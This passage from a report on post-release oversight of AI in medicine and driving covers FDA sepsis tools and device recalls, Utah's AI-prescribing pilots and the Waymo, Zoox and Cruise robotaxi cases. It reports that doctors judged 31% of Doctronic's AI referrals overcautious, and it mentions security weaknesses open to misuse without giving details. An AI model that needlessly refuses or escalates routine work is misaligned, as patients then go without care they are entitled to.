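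Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues reported in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024) that the ImmunoScore had an AUC of 0.81 at hospitals that had not supplied the development data. That is slightly below the range for Epic's second version, but the comparison is unfair to the ImmunoScore because all its patients had a suspected infection. The AUC for Epic's model also counts patients without one, such as people with broken wrists, who are easier to distinguish from sepsis patients.

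The FDA's authorisation therefore doesn't show that the ImmunoScore is more accurate. The advantage is that the FDA examined the evidence for a stated group of patients before hospitals could buy the product. The drawback is that the ImmunoScore cannot help patients whose infection nobody has suspected, who could benefit most from a warning.

### Why reports of harm miss a gradual decline

Once a device is on the market, federal rules require its maker to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The maker must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors and patients can file reports voluntarily. These duties don't apply to software that doesn't meet the definition of a device.

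The system works best when a fault is obvious, such as a pump stopping. It is poorly suited to performance drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because its patients, its data or medical practice have changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan had to pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that there were too many. Even then, it was unclear whether the model had become less accurate or was correctly flagging an unusual number of very sick people.

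A gradual loss of sensitivity is harder to notice than a flood of alerts. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year, and the share its model catches falls from 60% to 50%. The model now misses 500 cases a year instead of 400, but each of the extra 100 looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, so nobody has a reason to report it.

The hospital could detect the decline by counting. With about 190 cases, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months of the 2026 study, so it could collect enough in under three weeks.

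However, the count can mislead because the model may influence it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt staff to order them, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the new version arrived.

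### What recalls of AI devices show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that many faults were present at release and that better testing might have caught them. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though, because many AI devices were new and there had been little time for late recalls.

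Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of maker, the clearance period and the medical specialty. Ren and colleagues also found this link in a similar set of devices. Neither study can show that missing trials caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies' devices may also have more users, which would make it more likely that someone finds a fault.

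A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety, since a device that nobody checks is unlikely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues also could not count faults that manufacturers fixed through ordinary software updates.

### The FDA looks for a way to measure performance in use

In September 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA acknowledged that many devices are evaluated mainly on existing data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It also asked what data people use, what prompts closer investigation and how they respond when performance declines. The document proposed no new rules.

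No binding requirements have followed. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put its final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use on the "B-list", its second tier of priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The most concrete step is a contract that the FDA awarded to ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, which announced it on 3 December (ECRI, 2026). According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals, using more than 12 months of data, and publish the results on public dashboards. It will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results will not be available soon. The contract covers medical devices, so it may leave out decision support software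 that is exempt from the definition of a medical device.

Until then, most of the work falls to hospitals. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advises them to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

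## Utah's pilots of AI that prescribes medicines

US hospitals mostly have to organise their own checks on medical AI after release. Utah has made checks by doctors a condition of release for two AI systems that prescribe medicines. One, from the New York company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The other, from Nolla Health, writes first prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, doctors check every prescription at first and fewer later.

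### How the state waives its rules

Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a company whose software prescribed on its own would normally break state law. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive such rules for a trial of one product by one company. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also agree. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. A trial lasts up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, and the Office can end it at any time for any reason.

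Outside clinicians review each medical proposal and usually ask for several rounds of changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also red-teams a demonstration version of the product, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. A signed agreement permits a trial, but the state stresses that the agreement is not an approval of the product. IDx had to finish its trial before selling its eye test, whereas Doctronic and Nolla collect much of their evidence from paying customers.

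The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The Division promised in it not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company kept to the terms. It also promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. This weakens the Office's assurance that a licensed doctor answers for every prescription, though patients can still sue. Before companies enrol a patient, the Office now requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI errors or to self-insure.

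### Doctronic's renewals

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system compares the label with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

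The system must pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The permitted list has about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

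The original agreement had three stages. In the first, doctors would review every renewal for 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. In the second, they would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy. In the third, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The Office has since changed the first stage, so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. The second stage may also have changed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in that stage.

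Doctronic sends the state a monthly report that includes the numbers of approvals and refusals, how often doctors agreed, complaints, and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of.

### Nolla's first prescriptions

Nolla's system has a harder task because it must assess the condition as well as choose the treatment. Adults supply photographs of their face and answer set questions, and the system picks from a fixed list of treatment plans. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. "Hard stops" make it refuse or escalate certain cases, including severe acne, pregnancy and patients under 18.

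*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is final. From then until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the reviews in the second stage are daily and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

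The Office's FAQ differs on several details. It calls for two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly checks of at least 10% of cases in the third. The reviewers' independence is also unclear, because Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot.

Nolla must report any severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can therefore tighten supervision without ending the pilot.

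### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

If Nolla's first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 cases without one, it could be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167. The table gives these limits for both pilots' stages, and the chance that a rarer error would not appear at all.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 error |
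|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 90% | 99% |
| 250 (Doctronic, original first stage) | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, original first two stages) | 0.24% | 29% | 88% |

Showing that the rate of serious errors was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases.

The acceptable error rate depends on the medicine. A rate of 0.6% might be tolerable for an acne cream, since a badly chosen one may irritate the skin and the patient can stop using it. The same rate would be far too high for a blood thinner, since a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed.

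The calculation assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 500 apparently clean cases doubles to 1.2%. A doctor who reviews a prescription the next day also cannot see a side effect that takes months to develop.

Doctronic's 250 patients are spread across 190 medicines, an average of little more than one patient per medicine, so the Office was right to require 250 prescriptions in each group. But a group can still mix drugs with different risks. For example, the agreement puts aspirin in the same class as the stronger blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the Office's groups follow those classes, most of the 250 prescriptions in that group could be for aspirin.

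The revised rule also counts prescriptions, and one patient may have several. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients immediately come back to renew a second or third medicine. The state learns less from three renewals for one person than from renewals for three people.

Once doctors check only a sample of renewals, they will seldom find a rare error. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 contained a serious error, doctors checking 10% would find one about every ten months.

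### Whether results or counts decide

Doctronic's original agreement listed what the company would measure, including how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no minimum scores. The only numerical condition for reducing review was the number of patients. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that Doctronic must also show "consistent safety" before the second stage. The Office must approve the move and can refuse if the results are poor, but the letter did not define "consistent".

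The Office has set clearer conditions for Nolla. Physicians must agree with the system in at least 95% of cases, and the system must not miss any hard stops. According to the FAQ, this record must hold "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

With 100 cases, the 95% rule would stop most systems that are much worse than intended. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time. But agreement is not the same as safety, because the rule counts a dispute over two similar creams the same as a dangerous mistake, and doctors may approve something that later proves harmful.

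The rule on hard stops is stricter, but its value depends on how many patients should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 should, and the system catches all ten, it could still have a miss rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The state could get better evidence by testing the system on many simulated patients who should trigger a hard stop.

A count also loses value when the software changes. After doctors judged some of Doctronic's referrals too cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The original agreement doesn't require the count to restart after such an update.

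### Doctronic's first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, such as laboratory results. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

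A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, which raised the share approved by at least one doctor from 91% to 97%. The second review could not have lowered the approval rate, because it did not check for mistakes among the renewals that the first doctor had approved. Under Nolla's 95% rule, Doctronic would pass at 97% but fail at 91%.

Some of the disagreement is probably normal. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, the Office reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the independent review the Office has started will be better evidence.

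About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The Office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, because it had left most of the work of measuring them to later stages. Pavelle argues that easier renewals will help because failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. But he attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting medicines, including cost, and the pilot has not shown how much of that 30% it can fix.

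### Objections and replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor should look for side effects and check whether the treatment still works. Without that review, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

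The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it did not address the board's concern about what would happen once doctors stopped reviewing every renewal. The Office has since set up a working group with the board, which now reviews proposals before approval.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension and warned that busy doctors might approve the AI's decisions without properly checking them. It also criticised companies for relying on their own studies, done in settings unlike those of the pilots. For example, Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, which is weak evidence about renewing long-term medicines.

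Another objection is that pharmacy records show what a patient received but usually not laboratory results or new diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that this information matters most for chronic disease, but it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. A strict requirement would exclude some patients without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. The Office also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew medicines without full records.

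The Office tightened the rules for riskier drugs. It removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and later butalbital, a headache medicine. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. Any worrying answer would go to a doctor. For the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, it proposed a recent blood test, even though the list was supposed to leave out drugs that need routine tests. This suggests that the first review of the list missed some risks.

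The memorandum also challenged Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals. It now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

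Independent security testers found that people trying to misuse Doctronic's system might be able to exploit weaknesses in it. The Office replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. But the assurance about typical users doesn't cover people trying to misuse the system, and a clean record with ordinary patients is little evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

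### Are these systems medical devices?

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is still unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot. Legal scholars have raised the same questions about Doctronic.

The federal exemption for decision support software probably does not cover Nolla, because the system analyses photographs of the patient's skin to assess a medical condition. Doctronic has a better case for the exemption while a doctor reviews every renewal and can see the AI's reasons. That case weakens once the system issues renewals itself, because it then makes the decision instead of helping a professional make it.

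The Office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, and Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot can therefore continue without a decision on whether the system is a medical device. If the FDA decided that it was, it would have little precedent to follow, because Doctronic uses generative AI and no device on the FDA's list does.

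## Waymo, Zoox and the decision to remove the human driver

Utah lets a prescribing AI work alone only after doctors have reviewed its first few hundred cases. Robotaxi companies take a similar step when they remove the safety driver, a trained employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over if the software makes a mistake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a safety driver by the end of June 2026, according to its *Safety Impact*. Amazon's Zoox has built a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could take over.

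### California's permits

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but no federal standard tests how well a vehicle drives itself. Regulators wrote the standards for cars with human drivers, whom the states tested and licensed. Waymo installs its system in conventional models such as the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which can meet every federal standard whether or not the software drives well.

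In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the software may drive. It adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the steps. A company first tests with a safety driver. After 50,000 miles it can move on to testing without one, and after another 50,000 miles it can apply for a deployment permit, which allows it to serve the public. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each step.

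A company that wants to charge for driverless rides also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. In an August letter to Waymo, the CPUC (2026) explained that it checks for a DMV deployment permit and insurance, and otherwise focuses on passenger matters, because road safety is the DMV's job.

The test miles must cover the vehicle's "operational design domain", meaning the conditions it is built to drive in, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The domain plays the same role as a medical device's intended use. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain. Certain later changes require another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to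 Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), seven kinds of change count, ranging from the level of automation to the days on which the vehicles run.

The mileage requirement gives a company time to find common faults, but meeting it doesn't by itself show that the system is as safe as a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver has a 69% chance of covering 100,000 miles without one, and a system that crashed twice as often would still have a 47% chance.

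Much more depends on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. It must cover what happens when a part fails and when every part works but the software misjudges the situation, as well as cybersecurity and the AI itself. Federal regulators have invited companies to publish safety assessments for nearly a decade, but Covington notes that these are voluntary and mostly high-level descriptions. California's DMV will evaluate the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts.

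To grant a deployment permit, California's DMV must find that the company has tested enough to show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injuries. The rules do not define "unreasonable", which leaves the department a lot of discretion. It can also limit a permit holder's fleet size, its vehicles' speeds, and the locations and weather in which they operate, or revoke the permit. The company must certify that it is satisfied its vehicles are safe. California therefore combines pre-market approval with self-certification.

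### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", the same phrase the DMV uses. It means that the risk remaining after all precautions is low enough to accept. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) classifies such definitions as relative, because they depend on how much risk people will tolerate. Applying one therefore requires someone to decide how much risk is tolerable.

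Waymo's evidence comes from simulation, closed test tracks and public roads. It made its first fully driverless trip on public roads in 2015. By late 2020 it had driven more than 20 million miles on them, most with a trained operator in the driver's seat (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo now applies before it releases new software, enters a new area or changes its vehicle.

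Six of the criteria concern driving. In one, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out in front, and compares its system with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already watching the danger. The system must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. In another, Waymo predicts the system's crash rate per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with a human benchmark. The prediction draws on real collisions and on simulations of how near misses might have ended. The remaining four cover traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, situations likely to cause severe injuries, and how often the car stops where it shouldn't or gets stranded.

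The other six criteria mostly concern Waymo's engineering. The company must have analysed hazards (including cyberattacks), tested the system against its requirements and dealt with known bugs. Any risk that remains above "very low" needs individual review and a deadline for resolving it. Waymo must also be able to monitor its cars in service and suspend all or part of the service.

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the evaluation begins. The team responsible for each method reports its results to a committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board weighs the twelve results together rather than requiring a pass on each, but a single event has been enough to block a release.

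The board also sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, divides those miles between cities and approves a plan for a phased rollout. The mileage cap limits the harm a mistaken approval can do. If a new release had an undetected fault that injured someone once every million miles, a cap of two million miles would keep the expected number of injuries to two.

The rollout to passengers is also gradual. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon remove the safety drivers in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees riding at first. In Houston it took riders from a waiting list in February and opened the service to everyone in August, after carrying more than 100,000 people.

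Outsiders cannot tell how demanding this process is, because Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum figures, but only after agreeing on what to measure. That is a fair point about common standards, but it doesn't explain why Waymo could not publish its own targets. All the decision-makers work for the company. The safety case provides an internal check, since the people who write it do not run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. IDx, by contrast, discussed its accuracy targets with the FDA before its trial and published them with the results.

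### Why testing alone could not settle the question

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least as safe, we need it to drive *n* miles without a death, where *n* is large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

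(1 − 0.0000000109)^*n* = 0.05

The solution is about 275 million miles, which follows from the rule of three (3 divided by 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Even that assumes no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion, and with two, about 578 million. Showing that the fleet was at least 20% safer than human drivers would take about 344 million miles without a death. No company could drive that far with test cars before launching a service. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) makes the same point, citing the cost of trial driving and the possible risk to the public.

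Companies can learn about less serious crashes much sooner because they are more common. Human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is no higher. But that result would cover injuries in general, and a system could be good at avoiding minor collisions and still be bad at avoiding the rare fatal ones.

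Software updates make the comparison with human drivers even harder, because each release may drive differently. Suppose Waymo drove 5 million miles a week and replaced its software every four weeks. Each release would cover 20 million miles, and if its death rate matched that of human drivers, it would have an 80% chance of covering that distance without a death. The absence of deaths during one release would therefore be almost no evidence of how its safety compares with that of human drivers.

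Waymo combines miles from different releases in its crash comparison, and points out that researchers also pool different versions when they study technologies such as automatic braking. This keeps useful information, since most of the system carries over after an update, but it could hide a bad release among many good ones. For each new release, Waymo relies on the twelve criteria, which include a check for whether predicted crash performance has got worse.

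### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every qualifying crash regardless of who was at fault. The table shows roughly how many crashes Waymo had by the end of June 2026 and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
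|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from a standard calculation on those counts. It treats the human benchmark as exact, so the intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the benchmark.

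Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The largest absolute reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

The 95% reduction for serious injuries is impressive but is based on only three crashes. Waymo classifies crash severity from police reports, and puts a crash in an "unknown" category if it cannot get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91%. The other results are based on many more crashes, so a few late reports are unlikely to change them much.

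A low average can also hide a specific fault, and Waymo has had to recall its software to correct some.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo produced the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo publishes a list that links the crashes it counts to those reports. It has also published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Critics therefore tend to object more to the benchmark than to the crash count.

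Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Nobody knows whether this national estimate is right for Waymo's five areas. Even without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, largely because the human benchmark varies by location. Waymo's own rate is fairly similar everywhere, at between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, but the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes, but it cannot yet adjust for time of day. The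 comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow, so the results provide little evidence about safety on freeways or in snow.

Another objection is that an average including drunk and tired drivers is too easy to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a comparison with careful drivers. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be about 64%. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addresses a related concern, that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models.

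Robotaxis also spend some of their time empty, which probably explains part of the reduction in injuries, since there are fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Finally, Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact with another vehicle, even if its car may have contributed. If a Waymo braked sharply and the two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count. Police records omit such vehicles when the driver is human, so including them only for Waymo would make the comparison unfair. But leaving them out means that one possible harm of robotaxis, confusing other drivers, is partly unmeasured.

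Together, these objections could reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but they are very unlikely to eliminate it on the city streets where Waymo operates.

### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it does not show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The calculation requires those miles to be driven without a death, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

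At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271 million miles, on average. If a fleet had one death over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles (at 95% confidence), well above the human rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads. It also counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes, and one fatal crash can involve several vehicles or kill several people.

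Indirect evidence makes it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Waymo had about 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a category that includes fatal crashes. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions can include only the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and automated cars may have other kinds of fatal crash.

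### The Zoox exemption

Zoox faced an additional obstacle because of its vehicle's design. The vehicle has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, according to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision on robotaxi services. Nobody can drive the vehicle, so people in it don't need this equipment, but federal standards assume a human driver. Zoox could not certify that its vehicle complied, so it needed an exemption before running a commercial service.

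NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, granted Zoox an exemption from federal safety standards on 30 July 2026, the first of its kind for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. Federal law allows exemptions on four grounds, listed in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). One covers vehicles that the standards would keep off the market even though they are at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA found that Zoox's vehicle would provide "an equivalent level of safety", according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

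Like the FDA's test of "substantial equivalence", this uses another product as the comparator, and it has a similar limitation. Existing standards set no minimum for driving skill, so equivalence to a vehicle that meets them does not give the next company a driving score to match.

The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If each of the first 2,500 drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need just over two years to cover 275 million miles. The exemption therefore allows enough driving to produce a lot of evidence about injuries, but probably not a firm answer about deaths.

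NHTSA has usually attached few conditions to exemptions and fixed them for the life of the vehicle. It considers this impractical for automated vehicles, which may start on a few low-speed streets and later operate very differently. Zoox's exemption instead comes with an operating authorisation that NHTSA can widen, tighten or withdraw. The FDA's change control plans fix the permitted changes in advance, whereas NHTSA can wait to see how the vehicles perform before widening the authorisation.

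For now, Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times. Its vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. The company has to tell NHTSA about major software releases and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. It must also be able to stop every vehicle if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

These reports are also meant to help NHTSA write the missing driving standard, a process it began in March 2026. The agency is also funding A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium run with an arm of the engineering body SAE, to gather data and speed up the first performance standards for automated vehicles.

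The law requires any such standard to be objective. An objective standard is straightforward to write for brakes but harder for driving, because driving situations vary enormously and a company could tune its software to a short list of published ones. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) said its testing methods were still under development. They include simulation and track tests that mix real and virtual objects.

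### "Careful and competent" drivers in Britain, and the new UN rules

Waymo also plans a service in London, where the law uses a stricter human benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is closer to the attentive driver in Waymo's simulations than to the benchmark in its crash data.

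British courts have long experience with this idea, because the offence of careless driving depends on what a competent and careful driver would have done. But they apply it to one person's driving on one occasion. Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash per million miles, so a regulator cannot compare an automated system's crash rate with theirs. It will need to judge particular manoeuvres, rely on simulations or estimate how much better than average a careful driver is.

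The United Nations body that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, in a UN Regulation and a companion Global Technical Regulation. The US, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. NHTSA had summarised a draft of the Global Technical Regulation in January. That draft would require a manufacturer to have a system for managing safety throughout development, a credible testing environment and a valid safety case, and to monitor its vehicles after release. It also included requirements for how the vehicle drives and interacts with its users.

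This approach is close to California's and to Waymo's own, since all three rely heavily on a safety case. A manufacturer could reuse much of the same evidence in several countries. But two regulators could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The American vote did not create a federal driving standard, and NHTSA is still working on its own.

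## The Cruise crash and the recall of driving software

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that competed with Waymo. By mid-November California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise had recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

### The crash and its cause

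A human driver in another car hit the woman first and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car alongside, which moved right and braked hard but still hit her.

After a collision, Cruise's software was designed to either keep the car where it was or pull it over, depending on who else was involved, how severe the impact seemed and where the car was hit. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because other traffic may run into a stopped car, but it is dangerous when someone is lying on the ground in front of the car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman beneath it, and she was seriously hurt.

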